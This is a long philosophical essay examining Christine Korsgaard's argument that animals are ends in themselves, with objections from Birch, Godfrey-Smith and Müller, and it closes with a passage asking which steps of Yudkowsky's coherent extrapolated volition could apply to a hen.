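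Animals are organisms that perceive their surroundings and move around in them. In the 2011 paper, Korsgaard argues that perception alone would not help them, since a rabbit that noticed a fox but felt no urge to flee would soon die. So when perception began to evolve, about 600 million years ago, attraction and aversion evolved along with it, and in time so did more complex feelings such as boredom and curiosity. Clover is functionally good for a rabbit, as rain is for weeds, because it helps the rabbit survive. But the rabbit also finds the clover attractive and goes after it, making something functionally good for it the end of its action. Korsgaard calls this kind of good a final good, and on her theory there are final goods because there are animals. Her paper *The Origin of the Good* (2020) states more exactly that a conscious being has a final good when its conscious states track what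 is functionally good for it and so enable it to pursue that.

The rabbit doesn't have to think of the clover as good, which would take reason. Korsgaard says that animals' likes and dislikes usually, but not always, guide them to what is good for them, and that no animal enjoys medical treatment. She still counts the treatment as good for the animal, because the animal can appreciate the results. Her account therefore agrees with Feinberg's about the dog's vaccination.

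Feinberg took an animal's welfare to consist in satisfied appetites and purposes, but Korsgaard takes it to consist in functioning well. Since an animal's functioning is more or less the same thing as its life, she concludes that "life itself is the good". Pleasure is a way of perceiving this good, and also part of it, because an animal that functions well feels pleasure on the right occasions. In a lecture handout, Korsgaard complains that most philosophers treat the link between health and enjoyment as contingent. Hedonists, for instance, value health because it is pleasant and wards off pain. She thinks the link is much closer, because an animal that did not enjoy being in good condition would not survive.

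That is plausible about animals in general but harder to apply to a particular animal. A spayed cat can no longer reproduce, which is half of what Korsgaard regards as its function, but it isn't obvious that the cat has lost anything from its own point of view.

The idea that organisms have functions may also seem unscientific. Korsgaard replies that these functions exist from the organisms' own point of view, which arose as conscious selves evolved. This reply works better for rabbits than for weeds, which have no point of view. But her conclusion about animals doesn't depend on weeds, because she thinks only beings with conscious selves have a final good. So she draws the line at feeling, as the amended version of Feinberg's principle does.

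### Tethered value

According to Korsgaard, everything good is good for someone, and everything important is important to someone. She describes this by saying that value is "tethered". By "someone" she means, at least primarily, a human being or an animal.

There seem to be exceptions, such as a good hammer, which seems good simply because it drives nails well. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, part of a book in progress, answers that the hammer's merits depend on who is using it. It must be heavy enough to drive the nail but light enough for a person to control, and it would be no good to a fish. She says we should think of tools as prosthetic devices, which are good because they make their users better at what they are trying to do.

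Tethering matters more in the case of death. Peter Singer once imagined his daughter protesting that death would mean the loss of everything for their dog, Max. In the imagined conversation, he replies that they could have another dog bred, which would have good experiences in Max's place. Korsgaard objects that this treats Max as a mere location where good experiences happen. If Max's walks are good because they are good for Max, another dog's walks can't replace them, however much that dog enjoys them.

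Korsgaard also denies that human beings are more important than other animals, because there is no point of view from which anyone could rank them. A rabbit's life is no worse because it will never hear music, though people may feel sorry for it, since music isn't good for a creature that can't appreciate it. Tethering also casts doubt on adding one creature's good to another's.

Something can be good for someone without being something people should promote. A steady aim is good for a would-be assassin, but nobody needs to help him develop one. In the 2025 manuscript, Korsgaard says that anything good is good because it is good for someone. But only agents, who have to decide what to aim at, can judge that a thing is good in the sense that they ought to bring it about. Clover is good for the rabbit whether or not anyone cares, but that doesn't yet give anyone a reason to do anything. Someone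 could accept the theory so far and still ask, as they could ask Feinberg, why the rabbit's good should matter to them.

### The argument from choosing

Korsgaard answers by looking at what people take for granted when they pursue their own good. The clearest version of her argument is the one from 2012, which goes roughly like this:

1. A rational being can't decide to pursue an end unless she takes it to be good.
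2. To take an end to be good in this sense is to take it to be good absolutely, so that everyone has some reason to promote it or at least not to get in the way.
3. Most of the things people pursue have no value in themselves. They are, at most, good *for* the people who pursue them.
4. So when someone pursues such a thing, she treats what is good for her as good absolutely.
5. In doing this she claims to be an end in itself, a being whose good gives others reasons directly.
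6. She claims this standing as a being for whom things can be good or bad, and not only as a rational being.
7. Other animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
8. So anyone who makes rational choices is committed to regarding animals as ends in themselves.

The first premise comes from Korsgaard's account of the will. She holds that a being that can ask "But should I?" and then goes ahead has in effect answered yes.

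The second premise is stronger than it may look. It implies that if a man has good reason to save up for a telescope, his neighbors have some reason, perhaps a very slight one, to want him to succeed, even if astronomy bores them. An egoist would deny this. Korsgaard defends the premise elsewhere, but her 2012 paper addresses readers who already grant that people have legitimate claims on one another and aren't sure whether animals have any. Like Feinberg, she starts from something she expects her readers to accept. But she asks them to grant less than he does, since Kant and most people who deny that we owe animals anything also accept her starting point.

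The third premise comes from Kant. On Korsgaard's reading, he thought that people take things to be valuable because they desire them, rather than desiring them because they are valuable. The man wants the telescope because he is curious about the stars, and it would have no value if nobody were curious about anything.

An example illustrates the fourth and fifth steps. A woman with a migraine draws the curtains and asks her neighbors to turn down their music. If they asked why she wanted the pain to stop, she could say only that it hurts. Yet she expects them to treat her pain as a reason to turn the music down, and she would be indignant if they said that it was bad only for her and so was not their concern. She assumes that what matters to her matters absolutely, not just to her. Korsgaard thinks that people can assume this only if they take themselves to matter.

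Suppose a rabbit has a thorn in its paw. It licks the paw and keeps its weight off it. Unlike the woman, it can't make a claim on others, and it has no idea that its pain could be a reason for someone else to act. But her claim rested only on the pain being bad for the one who had it, and this is just as true of the rabbit. If she thinks this was enough in her own case, she needs to explain why it isn't enough in the rabbit's.

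Kant would say that there is one, because the woman values herself for her rational nature. Korsgaard departs from him here, at the sixth step, for several reasons. One is that although only a rational being has to presuppose anything about its own value when it acts, it doesn't follow that the presupposition is only about rational beings.

Another reason that a choice can't express only respect for one's own autonomy is that this respect depends on a decision already made. Suppose a woman decides to grow vegetables. She has committed herself to weeding the garden later, even on days when she doesn't feel like it, and when she weeds she is respecting her own decision. According to Korsgaard, this is what it means to respect one's own autonomy. But the woman couldn't have decided to grow vegetables out of respect for that decision, because she hadn't made it yet. She had only the thought that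 growing vegetables would be good for her.

Korsgaard adds that many things people value, such as food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain and fear, are good for them because they are animals, not because they are rational.

In the 2011 paper, Korsgaard distinguishes a weaker version of the argument from a stronger one. The weaker version relies only on the interests that people and animals share. When people make it a moral law that nobody may make them suffer for someone else's ends, they object partly to the suffering, and a rabbit can suffer too. The stronger version covers everything people value, including things rabbits don't care about, such as science and philosophy. Even when a woman considers her work in philosophy worth doing, the self she values is the one for whom things can be good or bad, which Korsgaard calls her animal self. The weaker version is easier to accept but seems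 to prove less. It shows that we shouldn't hurt the rabbit, whereas the stronger version shows that the rabbit is an end in itself, so its whole good counts. Philosophers can dispute the stronger version at the second and sixth steps in particular.

### Lawmakers and those the law protects

If the argument works, a rabbit is an end in itself only in the sense that the law protects its good, while a person is also an end in itself as a lawmaker whose choices others must respect. Korsgaard understands why Kant did not separate these two senses. Kant held that all value comes from acts of lawmaking, and it's natural to infer from this that only lawmakers are ends in themselves.

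But the people who make a law and the people it protects need not be the same. Kant accepted this in politics. His "passive citizens", who included women, children, apprentices and house servants, couldn't vote, but the state protected their rights. Laws against murder and theft also protect foreigners. Korsgaard imagines a country where only men can vote and they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. If a man tries to silence a woman, she can make a claim on him under that law even though she had no part in making it, because he accepts its authority. In the same way, rational beings can make moral laws that protect animals, even though animals can neither make laws nor understand them.

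A defender of Kant might say this shows only that people have duties concerning rabbits, not duties to them, just as people may have a duty not to deface a beautiful painting but don't owe it to the painting. Korsgaard answers with Feinberg's assumption that people owe a duty to those whose interests the law is meant to protect. A law against defacing paintings protects the people who want to look at them, but a law against tormenting rabbits can protect the rabbits.

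Korsgaard recognizes that Feinberg's idea can't simply be carried over from civil law to morality. Legislators can rely on morality to decide which interests a civil law should protect, but moral laws are supposed to be fundamental, so there is nothing earlier to rely on. She therefore needs the argument from choosing. By claiming that their own good matters, people settle that morality protects the interests of all beings for whom things can be good or bad.

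Korsgaard can also explain why the rabbit's lack of a will makes less difference than Kant supposed. Even between two people, Ben can obligate Anna only because her own will includes a law that she should respect his choices. If her will also includes a law that she should treat every being with a good of its own as an end, then the rabbit obligates her too. Korsgaard writes that animals may not be able to obligate people through their wills but can do so "through their natures". She concedes that Kant was partly right, because animals don't make claims on people under laws that people and animals have made together. People have to make those claims on themselves on the animals' behalf.

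The two ways of being an end in itself lead to different kinds of treatment. Respecting a lawmaker means, among other things, not forcing or tricking her, because then she has no chance to consent. It's hard to treat a stray cat that way, since somebody has to trick it into a baited trap to get it to a shelter, and it has no say in who takes it home. Korsgaard says that we may still deal with animals in ways they would plausibly consent to if they could. The arrangement must be fair, benefit both sides and let the animal live something like its own sort of life. She thinks that keeping dogs as companions or for search and rescue might pass this test, and that killing animals for food does not.

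This is a little like asking what Fred would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was, except that Fred chooses for reasons, so a helper can work out his choice by correcting his mistake. The cat has no similar mistake to correct. In practice, people decide what a cat would consent to by working out what would be good for it, so the appeal to consent seems to add little to the appeal to its good.

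### How the argument has changed

Korsgaard's earlier argument, in a 1986 paper on Kant, was that humanity, meaning the capacity to choose ends rationally, is the condition of all value, and that people must therefore value it. This seemed to leave animals out. Readers also objected that the condition of all value need not itself be valuable. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) says she no longer needs the principle they objected to. She now thinks that valuing people means treating the objects of their interests or choices as worth pursuing, so anyone who treats her own interests as worth pursuing already values herself.

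Korsgaard first made her main argument about animals in the 2004 lecture. There she used "natural good" for whatever helps a car, a plant or an animal to function, and said that animals have a good in a deeper sense than plants, and plants in a deeper sense than cars. She was unsure where moral concern should stop. Because an animal's good develops out of the kind of good that plants have, she admitted in a footnote, "at the risk of being thought a complete lunatic", that she was tempted to extend the argument to plants. She also wondered about machines, since many people wince when someone breaks a good tool, and suggested that moral standing might come in degrees or kinds.

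Her later work draws the line more firmly. In the 2011 paper, "natural good" means only what is good or bad from a creature's own point of view, and she introduces the idea that value is tethered. The 2012 paper limits the relevant sense of "good for" to beings with attitudes such as desires, pains, fears and loves. Her 2018 book, also called *Fellow Creatures*, uses the terms "functional good" and "final good", and in her summary of it she attributes moral standing to all sentient beings. According to Sebo, her earlier work aimed to show that anyone who values anything must value all rational beings as ends, and the book extends this to all sentient beings.

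The 2012 paper also extends the argument from moral claims to legal rights. Kant thought that legal rights exist to protect freedom, which seems to exclude animals. But he also thought that people have no choice but to live off the earth, and so must presuppose that they have a right to do so. Korsgaard points out that animals are in the same position, and she sees no reason, except a religious one, to think the earth belongs to humans alone. If it belongs to nobody, people's control over animals rests only on power. Kant held that it is wrong for one person to be wholly at another's mercy, even if the other is kind. Korsgaard thinks this is true of animals too, and that even well-meaning people can't have a rightful relationship with them without giving them some legal protection.

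In 2004, Korsgaard wrote that animal nature is an end in itself "because our own legislation makes it so", which can sound as if people had done animals a favor that they could later withdraw. In the 2025 manuscript, she gives more weight to what exists before anyone legislates, saying that the good came into existence with life. But she still holds that only rational agents can turn a rabbit's good into a reason, by seeing it as something they ought to bring about. Her best answer to the worry is that people aren't free to repeal this law, because they commit themselves to it whenever they treat their own good as worth pursuing. If they refused to treat it that way, she said in 2004, they would have no reasons to act at all.

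## Does Korsgaard's argument succeed?

Korsgaard claims that anyone who makes rational choices is committed to thinking that animals matter, so even an unsympathetic person couldn't deny it without contradicting herself. This is easier to refute than the claim that animals matter, because her critics only have to describe someone who chooses rationally and doesn't have that commitment.

### From rational beings to sentient ones

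In her early work on Kant, Korsgaard reasoned backward from the things people choose to what makes those things good. For example, a telescope isn't good in all circumstances, so if a man wants one, something else must make it good. His wanting it isn't enough, since people want many things that would make them miserable. It might be good because it will make him happy, but Kant thought that even happiness is good only if the person deserves it, which depends on having a good will. Korsgaard took a good will to be the perfected form of the capacity for rational choice, and she concluded that this capacity is the condition of all other value.

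A rabbit can be happy, but it can't deserve or fail to deserve its happiness, and on Korsgaard's view it can't choose rationally. So she couldn't extend this argument to animals just by replacing "rational" with "sentient". The regress ends at something rabbits lack, and a Kantian who accepts it has good reason to limit moral standing to rational choosers.

Korsgaard's later argument therefore has to stand on its own. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, compares the two arguments and finds that they differ mainly in when a person has to regard her own ends as good. On the earlier argument, choosing makes them good, so a woman deciding between soup and a nap has no basis for her choice. On the later one, as with the vegetable garden, she must already see some good in each, which she can do only by valuing herself as a sentient being that gets hungry and tired.

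Birch imagines an orthodox Kantian who grants that people can and often do value themselves as sentient beings, but denies that they *must*. Korsgaard's examples of things that are good for people as animals include food, comfort and freedom from pain. But someone could value these only because they help a person to reason, since nobody thinks well while starving or in agony. Sex for enjoyment is harder to explain this way, but Kant saw no good in it and could still act rationally. Korsgaard replies that it is arbitrary to value only the rational part of oneself. Birch agrees, and adds that it would be monkish, but a person who is arbitrary in this way can still make rational choices.

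He seems to be right that such a person is possible, though very few people are like this. Suppose a woman has a mild toothache on her day off. Her head is clear and she has nothing in particular to think about. If she valued only her reason, she would have no reason to take an aspirin. Nearly everyone would take one, because the tooth hurts. So Korsgaard's premise is true of almost everybody, but as a fact about what people care about, not as the condition of choosing at all that she wanted it to be.

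In 2004, Korsgaard also asked readers to imagine that they are about to lose their reason permanently and can decide now whether someone will torture them afterward. She thought that anyone who claimed not to care would be lying or deceiving themselves. Critics answer that some people sincerely don't care, and that those who do may care only because the victim will be what is left of *them*, just as people care about what happens to their corpses without thinking that corpses are ends in themselves. The comparison is not very good, because people who dread torture dread how it will feel, and nobody expects a corpse to feel anything. But the suggestion that people care about their own animal nature because it is theirs still needs an answer.

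If the woman with the toothache thinks that her pain matters simply because it is hers, consistency requires at most that she let others think the same about theirs, and a rabbit can't think that. But this reasoning would also rule out the claims of other people, which a Kantian wants to keep. He needs a feature that he shares with other people but not with rabbits. The obvious candidate is the power to treat one's own good as important absolutely. Korsgaard thinks that things become good absolutely because rational beings treat them that way, so on her own view this power is remarkable. A Kantian can say that this power is what he values in himself, which returns him to Kant's position.

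Korsgaard's best reply is that having the power to confer a status doesn't make one the only candidate for it. A registrar's signature can make a marriage valid, even though the registrar isn't one of the people getting married. Her early work did tie receiving value to the power to confer it, but through a principle she no longer relies on. Without that principle, the Kantian has no special reason to think that only those who confer value can receive it. But Korsgaard hasn't shown that he contradicts himself by saying that the chooser is what he values, so neither can compel the other to concede at this step.

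Many defenders of animals would point out to the Kantian that infants and people with severe dementia don't make rational choices either. Korsgaard rejects this argument. She holds that a person with dementia is a rational being who cannot function as such a being should, and that we shouldn't confuse a defective being with a different kind of being. This allows a Kantian to include every human being and still leave out animals. But the Kantian would then have to explain why it matters what kind of being someone is. Those who tied rights to moral capacities faced the same difficulty.

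### Good for anyone in the same shoes

Another criticism concerns the premise that people regard their own ends as giving everyone else a reason. If correct, it would undermine the claims of people as well as those of animals.

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, argues that Korsgaard confuses recognizing that an end is good for anyone in a certain situation with having a reason to promote it from one's own. Korsgaard says that something good absolutely is good "from everyone's point of view", and then treats this as meaning that it belongs to a common good that everyone can pursue together. But suppose a man gets up at five every morning to train for a marathon. He thinks anyone could see that this makes sense, and that anyone with his ambitions would be right to do the same. It doesn't follow that he thinks his neighbors have any reason to want him to finish.

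Godfrey-Smith imagines two people who each want the other's poorly guarded possessions. Each can see that the other is acting sensibly, and neither has been given a reason to hold back. Korsgaard would say that theft isn't fully rational, because the thief's principle must be acceptable to everyone whose ends count. Godfrey-Smith thinks this only repeats the problem, because the victim can accept the thief's principle in the sense of seeing why someone in that position would act on it. Korsgaard also compares reasons for action with reasons for belief, which she says must be the same for everyone. Godfrey-Smith answers that reasons for belief can also differ from person to person. A detective may understand why her colleague suspects the butler but not suspect him herself, because she has seen different evidence.

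Korsgaard points out that people expect others not to interfere with their projects without an important reason, and even to help if the need arises. A skeptic could say that people merely hope for this, but that doesn't seem to fit every case. One example is the woman who asks her neighbors to turn down their music because she has a migraine. If thunder kept her awake instead, she would be just as miserable, but she wouldn't be indignant. Her indignation at the neighbors suggests she thinks that her pain gives them a reason to turn the music down, and that they are ignoring it.

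The marathon runner, by contrast, might be a little hurt if his neighbors took no interest in his training, but he would hardly think they had failed to respond to a reason. He would object if they blocked his path, but perhaps only because he thinks everyone is entitled to use the pavement for any purpose. So ordinary behavior supports Korsgaard's premise fairly well for pain and basic needs, but much less well for people's other goals. This favors the weaker version of her argument, which relies on the interests that people share with animals.

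In her earlier book *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard tried to close the gap by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that reasons are public by nature, so nobody can have a purely private reason. Godfrey-Smith accepts that such an argument might bring her closer to her conclusion, but he doubts that anything so elaborate is built into ordinary choices. His doubt seems right for a choice like whether to go for a run.

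None of this helps someone who thinks that other people have claims on her but animals don't. If her migraine gives her neighbors no reason to do anything, their pains give her no reason either, and she has to reject other people's claims along with those of animals. Godfrey-Smith favors large changes in farming and animal experiments, though he says he reaches this conclusion by a "less compulsory" path. His objection means that Korsgaard can't show that an egoist is inconsistent. But she may still have an argument against people who accept each other's claims, and her 2012 paper was written to persuade them.

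### When feelings and functions come apart

Korsgaard's account of an animal's good starts from the claim that organisms have a function, which is to survive and reproduce. Biologists also talk about functions, but mostly those of parts. The heart's function is to pump blood, which helps explain why animals have hearts. It's stranger to say that a whole rabbit has a function. Natural selection favored those of its ancestors that reproduced, but that fact about rabbits' origins doesn't set a standard that any rabbit has to meet.

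Korsgaard can accept this, because by "function" she means a way of working, not an assigned purpose. A rabbit's parts and activities keep the rabbit going, and biologists needn't object to that description. But the description fits survival much better than reproduction. Most Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver, spawn once and die soon afterward. Spawning is a disaster for the salmon if functioning well means keeping oneself going, even though the salmon has functioned perfectly if functioning well includes reproducing. Korsgaard says that a creature's well-functioning is essentially the same thing as her life, but the two conflict in the salmon.

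Korsgaard answers the charge of bad science by saying that the function exists from the organism's own point of view. This leads to a further difficulty, because she also thinks that pleasure is a way of perceiving what is good for one's functioning. If an animal's feelings determined its function, they could never be mistaken about it, and there would be nothing for them to perceive. But if its function is independent of its feelings, we need a reason to think that the function determines what is good for the animal when the two conflict.

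Chickens bred for meat are a real example. Breeders have given them such large appetites that the parent birds would become dangerously heavy if they ate as much as they wanted. Farms therefore ration the parent birds' food, which leaves them hungry for much of their lives. Korsgaard says that pleasure guides a *healthy* animal to what is good for it, so Korsgaard can say that breeding has spoiled these birds' appetites and that rationing is better for them than letting them eat as much as they want. That may well be true, but the hunger is still very bad for them.

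Korsgaard can say that the rationed bird's life is bad. In her view, feeling pleasure on the right occasions is part of functioning well, so feeling hungry on the wrong occasions is presumably part of functioning badly. But a bird that felt no hunger when it needed food would also be functioning badly, and it wouldn't be suffering. The rationed bird's life is so bad because of how the hunger feels, and her theory treats that feeling as one malfunction among others.

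Korsgaard could fix this by letting feelings count in their own right, alongside functioning. Feinberg's account needed a similar repair, since it left out pain that an animal has no beliefs about. The same change would help with creatures that feel but can't act. Korsgaard ties having a final good to being able to pursue it. She can treat a paralyzed dog as a damaged member of a kind that pursues its good, but she can't say the same about a whole kind of creature that felt pain and could never do anything about it, even though such creatures would still suffer.

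These objections don't threaten the moral standing of animals, because hunger is bad for the chicken on any plausible theory, and the argument from choosing requires only that things can be good or bad for a being. But they matter to anyone who has to decide what would be best for an animal. If feelings and functioning both count and sometimes conflict, neither good health nor eagerness to eat shows that the animal is doing well.

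### Adding one animal's good to another's

Korsgaard thinks the tethering of value rules out adding up goods that belong to different creatures, and she regards this as one of the two main differences between her view and utilitarianism. Suppose a kennel catches fire, and the keeper has time to reach either a room with two dogs or a room with one. Rescuing the two is better for them and worse for the third. There is nobody for whom it is better overall, so on her view the keeper can't say that it is simply better.

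A utilitarian can agree that everything good is good for someone and still add up the goods of different creatures, without supposing that anyone enjoys the total. He can say that each dog's life matters because it is good for that dog, and that the lives of the two dogs in one room together matter more than the life of the one dog in the other. Korsgaard can't easily resist this, because she holds that anyone who makes choices must treat each creature's good as something that everyone has reason to promote. If each dog gives the keeper a reason, it is hard to see why two reasons of the same kind shouldn't outweigh one.

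Korsgaard could answer that what we owe to one individual doesn't add to what we owe to another. Other philosophers have defended that position, but it needs a separate argument, since it doesn't follow from the fact that goods are always good for someone. Her view also gives the keeper little guidance. She says that people cannot possibly treat all animals as moral standards require, though she doesn't think this excuses treating them ruthlessly.

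### Does anyone owe the rabbit anything?

Even if people have to treat a rabbit's good as important, they might not owe the rabbit anything. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, argues that on Korsgaard's account people have duties "towards" animals in name only.

Korsgaard distinguishes two senses in which someone can owe a duty to another. Anna may owe Ben a duty because Ben has the authority to make the law that binds her, or because the law's content gives Ben a right. People owe duties to one another in both senses, but to animals only in the second, because the law's content protects them. But Kant already recognized duties that protect animals without depending on any authority animals have, and he called them duties *regarding* animals. Müller thinks Korsgaard has greatly expanded this class of duties and renamed it.

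He traces the problem to an assumption Korsgaard shares with Kant, that one person can make a claim on another only under a law they both accept. In her example, someone who isn't French demands something of a Frenchman on the ground that French law requires it. The demand gives the Frenchman a reason only if both also accept some further law, such as that everyone should obey the laws of their own country. A rabbit accepts no laws, so it seems unable to make a claim on anyone.

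Korsgaard's account of our duties concerning animals differs greatly from Kant's, which bases them on what cruelty does to a person's sympathy. Birch considers this reliance on sympathy the deepest flaw in Kant's position, because a person who never had any sympathy has none to lose, and so on Kant's view would do nothing wrong by torturing a dog. On Korsgaard's account, that person has the same duty as everyone else, because the duty rests on what torture does to the dog.

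Müller could accept this and say that she has found a better ground for a duty that still isn't owed to the dog. But if a man kicks the dog and breaks its leg, he has broken the law that protects it. To make up for what he did, he should pay for the leg to be treated, and the treatment is for the dog. Donating to an art museum or taking a course to improve his character wouldn't do. This suggests that the dog is the one he has wronged. Unlike Ben, the dog can't release him from the duty beforehand or forgive him afterward. So the dog lacks control over the duty, but people can still wrong it, and that is enough for moral standing.

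Müller also argues that Korsgaard fails to show that duties concerning animals are as important as duties to people, because she gives them a different basis, which suggests that they have less weight. But a different basis doesn't by itself imply less weight. Murdering a tourist is no less serious because the tourist had no part in making the country's laws. The comparison is imperfect, because a tourist is still a rational being and, for a Kantian, helps to make the moral law. That difference suggests where the weights might differ. A surgeon who operates on a woman against her will wrongs her by overriding her decision, as well as by causing any pain. He can't wrong a rabbit in the first way, but it doesn't follow that the rabbit's pain counts for less than hers.

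### Other Kantian accounts

Not all Kantians think Kant needs correcting. Müller lists Barbara Herman among those who defend his position as it stands. Others, such as Lara Denis, accept that people have no duties to animals but think the duty to cultivate sympathy requires far more than Kant supposed. Denis believes it requires vegetarianism, which Kant denied. This approach avoids every disputed step in Korsgaard's argument. But it protects animals only so far as their treatment affects human character, and Birch's example of the person without sympathy counts against it as much as against Kant.

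Korsgaard also considers what it would be like to live by these duties. Kant said people should be grateful to an old horse for its service. She doubts anyone can be sincerely grateful to a creature while believing it could never have a claim on them. Birch is less impressed by this objection, because Kant could recommend a substitute that has the warmth of love or gratitude without the belief that the animal is valuable for its own sake. But he thinks having to recommend this substitute would show how ugly Kant's view is.

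Allen Wood and Jens Timmermann, like Korsgaard, add duties to animals as a separate class and leave Kant's account of duties between people unchanged. Müller wants to change that account too, by giving up the assumption that duties to others depend on mutual constraint. Anna's duty not to hurt Ben would then no longer depend on Ben's part in making the law, and her duty not to hurt a rabbit could work in the same way. Müller admits that this might make Kant's ethics incoherent or turn it into an odd variety of utilitarianism, and he considers it trivial that Kant could have been kinder to animals if he had been a utilitarian like Peter Singer.

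Korsgaard may be closer to this position than Müller allows. If, as Korsgaard holds, Anna's own will binds her even when her duty is to Ben, then Ben's ability to make laws explains why Anna has to respect his decisions in particular, but not why he can obligate her at all. Korsgaard would have to loosen her requirement that both parties accept the law, but little else in her argument about animals seems to depend on it.

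### What is left without constructivism

Korsgaard is a constructivist about value: she thinks rational beings make things good absolutely rather than discovering that they are. A reader who thinks knowledge is valuable in itself can reject the argument's third premise, which says that most things people pursue are at most good for them. If the man wants a telescope because the stars are worth understanding, he doesn't have to assume anything about his own importance.

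That reader can still accept Korsgaard's account of how clover comes to be good for a rabbit, since nothing in it requires that people create value. She can also accept that if her neighbors should turn down their music because her migraine hurts, then she has the same sort of reason to pull a thorn out of a rabbit's paw, unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases. This holds whether she created the reason by choosing, as Korsgaard believes, or recognized one that was already there. Someone could still propose that the difference is her power to make choices and lay down laws, but that power seems much more relevant to whether others should respect her decisions than to whether they should care that she is in pain.

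In this reduced form, Korsgaard's argument is very close to Feinberg's. Feinberg asks readers to grant that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it. He needs no theory of rational choice or of where value comes from, but he has to add a separate moral premise, that cruelty wrongs the animal. Korsgaard hoped to derive that premise from a disputed theory of choice and the further claim that people value themselves as creatures and not just as choosers. If readers must already grant that their own good gives others a reason to act, she too relies on moral agreement. She asks for somewhat more of it than Feinberg does, because people can think their own pain is bad in itself without thinking that anyone else has to do anything about it.

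Korsgaard's argument supports more than Feinberg's, which supports a right against cruelty but only a weak claim to life. If a farmer painlessly kills a healthy young hen for food, Feinberg has little to object to. Korsgaard thinks the farmer has taken everything that was good for the hen. A trustee looking after the hen's interests would need Korsgaard's wider view, because a trustee who cared only about preventing pain would have no objection to the killing.

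The comparison with the migraine can be extended somewhat. People expect others not to starve, cage or kill them, partly because of what they would lose as creatures who eat, move about and go on living. A hen can lose all of this too. A reader who gives this reason in her own case doesn't need constructivism or a theory of functions to see that it applies to the hen.

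## Which steps of extrapolation can be carried out on an animal?

If a hen has a good of her own, one way to include her in the target is to extrapolate her volition along with everyone else's. Whether that is possible depends on what each phrase of CEV requires of her. Suppose she stands in a yard with two feeders. The left one held grain yesterday but is now empty. The right one is full, but its lid hides the grain. She walks to the left one.

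### A hen at two feeders

The hen's position is much like Fred's. She expects grain on the left, but if she **knew more**, having seen someone fill the right-hand feeder, she would go there instead. Fred can tell us he wanted the diamond and not the box, but the hen can't tell us whether she wants grain or the feeder she is used to. We have corrected a mistake only if she wants grain. We could find out which she wants by swapping the feeders for a few days and watching what she does.

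Other facts are harder to give the hen. Suppose the grain on the right is moldy and would damage her liver within a month. To know this, she would need some idea of livers and months. We could instead imagine that she had eaten the grain before and soon felt ill, since animals learn to avoid food that has made them sick, but this substitute works only when the effects come quickly. A hen vaccinated many times would know only that the needle hurts, and she would run from it sooner. So "knew more" has a clear meaning for facts a hen could learn by looking or tasting, but not for many of the facts her long-term welfare depends on.

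Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" include thinking smarter, provided that the change is a straightforward extension of existing mental processes, such as giving them more neurons. We could extend some of the hen's processes this way. If she judges roughly which feeder yields more grain for the effort, more brainpower could make her judgment more accurate. But an extra week helps Fred reach his banana because he spends it thinking up plans and rejecting the bad ones. If a wire fence separates the hen from the grain, she may well get round it within a week, but probably by wandering. For her to think it through as Fred does, we would probably have to add a process she lacks.

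To apply **"were more the people we wished we were"**, suppose the right-hand feeder once rattled and frightened the hen, and she has avoided it ever since. She would be better off without this fear. Fred would also be better off without his hatred of Steve, but the AI discounts the hatred because it finds in Fred's mind a hope to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they, being human, wish they were. The hen has no opinion of her fear. An AI could still discount the fear because it does her no good, but it would then be judging her interests and calling the result her volition.

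Hens live in flocks, so **"had grown up farther together"** partly applies to them. A model of the flock might predict that a dominant hen will drive this one away from the better feeder. But Yudkowsky wants the phrase to capture the ways people make one another nicer, including through moral argument. Living in a flock changes a hen's behavior but gives her no moral questions to argue about.

The phrases about **converging and cohering** require less of the hen. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in an extrapolation "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle", and an observer could look for both in a hen. If she would go to each of two feeders about half the time, the AI can leave both full. Agreement between hens can also be stronger or weaker, because Yudkowsky lets strong emotion, as well as settled philosophy, add weight to a wish.

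Under **"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"**, the AI first determines whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition, and only then works out what that volition wants. The first question has no answer for the hen's fear or her urge to peck a weaker bird. The programmers could count all her desires or leave out the harmful ones, but either way the rule would be theirs. **"Interpreted as we wish that interpreted"** has the same problem, because it lets people's extrapolated wishes rewrite the procedure, and a hen has no wishes about procedures.

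### How far away is a reflective hen?

An AI could try to model a hen who can reflect on her fear and say which of her desires should count. The problem with this is clearer under Yudkowsky's measure of distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual hen.

A hen can have a short-distance volition, even though nobody can explain anything to her. If we lift the lid of the right-hand feeder and she starts eating, this is a fair equivalent of Fred's readily agreeing once he hears where the diamond is. Taken literally, this measure puts everything except the hen's actual choice at long distance, which seems too strict.

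Reaching a medium-distance volition takes long education. In one example, Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and would need years of teaching before he could specify how to build one. Fred might not recognize the man he would become, but he could go through the education and understand each lesson as it came. No amount of teaching would lead a hen to ask whether her fear deserves to count. Her possible volitions are therefore either very close to what she wants now or completely beyond her.

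Yudkowsky can imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so, and he would leave the decision to people's medium-distance volitions. A hen has no medium-distance volition that could make this decision for her.

Yudkowsky also says that an extrapolation must climb from "the foothills of your current self". Fred already has some idea of wisdom, so we can ask what he would mean by it if he knew more, and then what that wiser Fred would mean by it. But whoever models a reflective hen has to decide how she will reflect, including whether she will care about next year or mind if another hen is in pain. Different decisions produce hens with different wishes, and the actual hen's mind gives us little reason to prefer one over another.

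Suppose one such model would give up dust baths for a library. If we offered the actual hen both, she would use the dust bath and ignore the library. Nothing she does would show that the library was her wish, although she wouldn't be rejecting the model's reasons, since she can't understand them.

Yudkowsky suggests that distance should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than a warning against it. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By this reasoning, a reflective hen's objections might deserve more attention than her requests. But we could place the most trust in objections she would have however we modeled her, such as an objection to being starved, and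 we can already learn about that one by observing a real hungry hen.

### Is it a mistake to ask what a dog's volition is?

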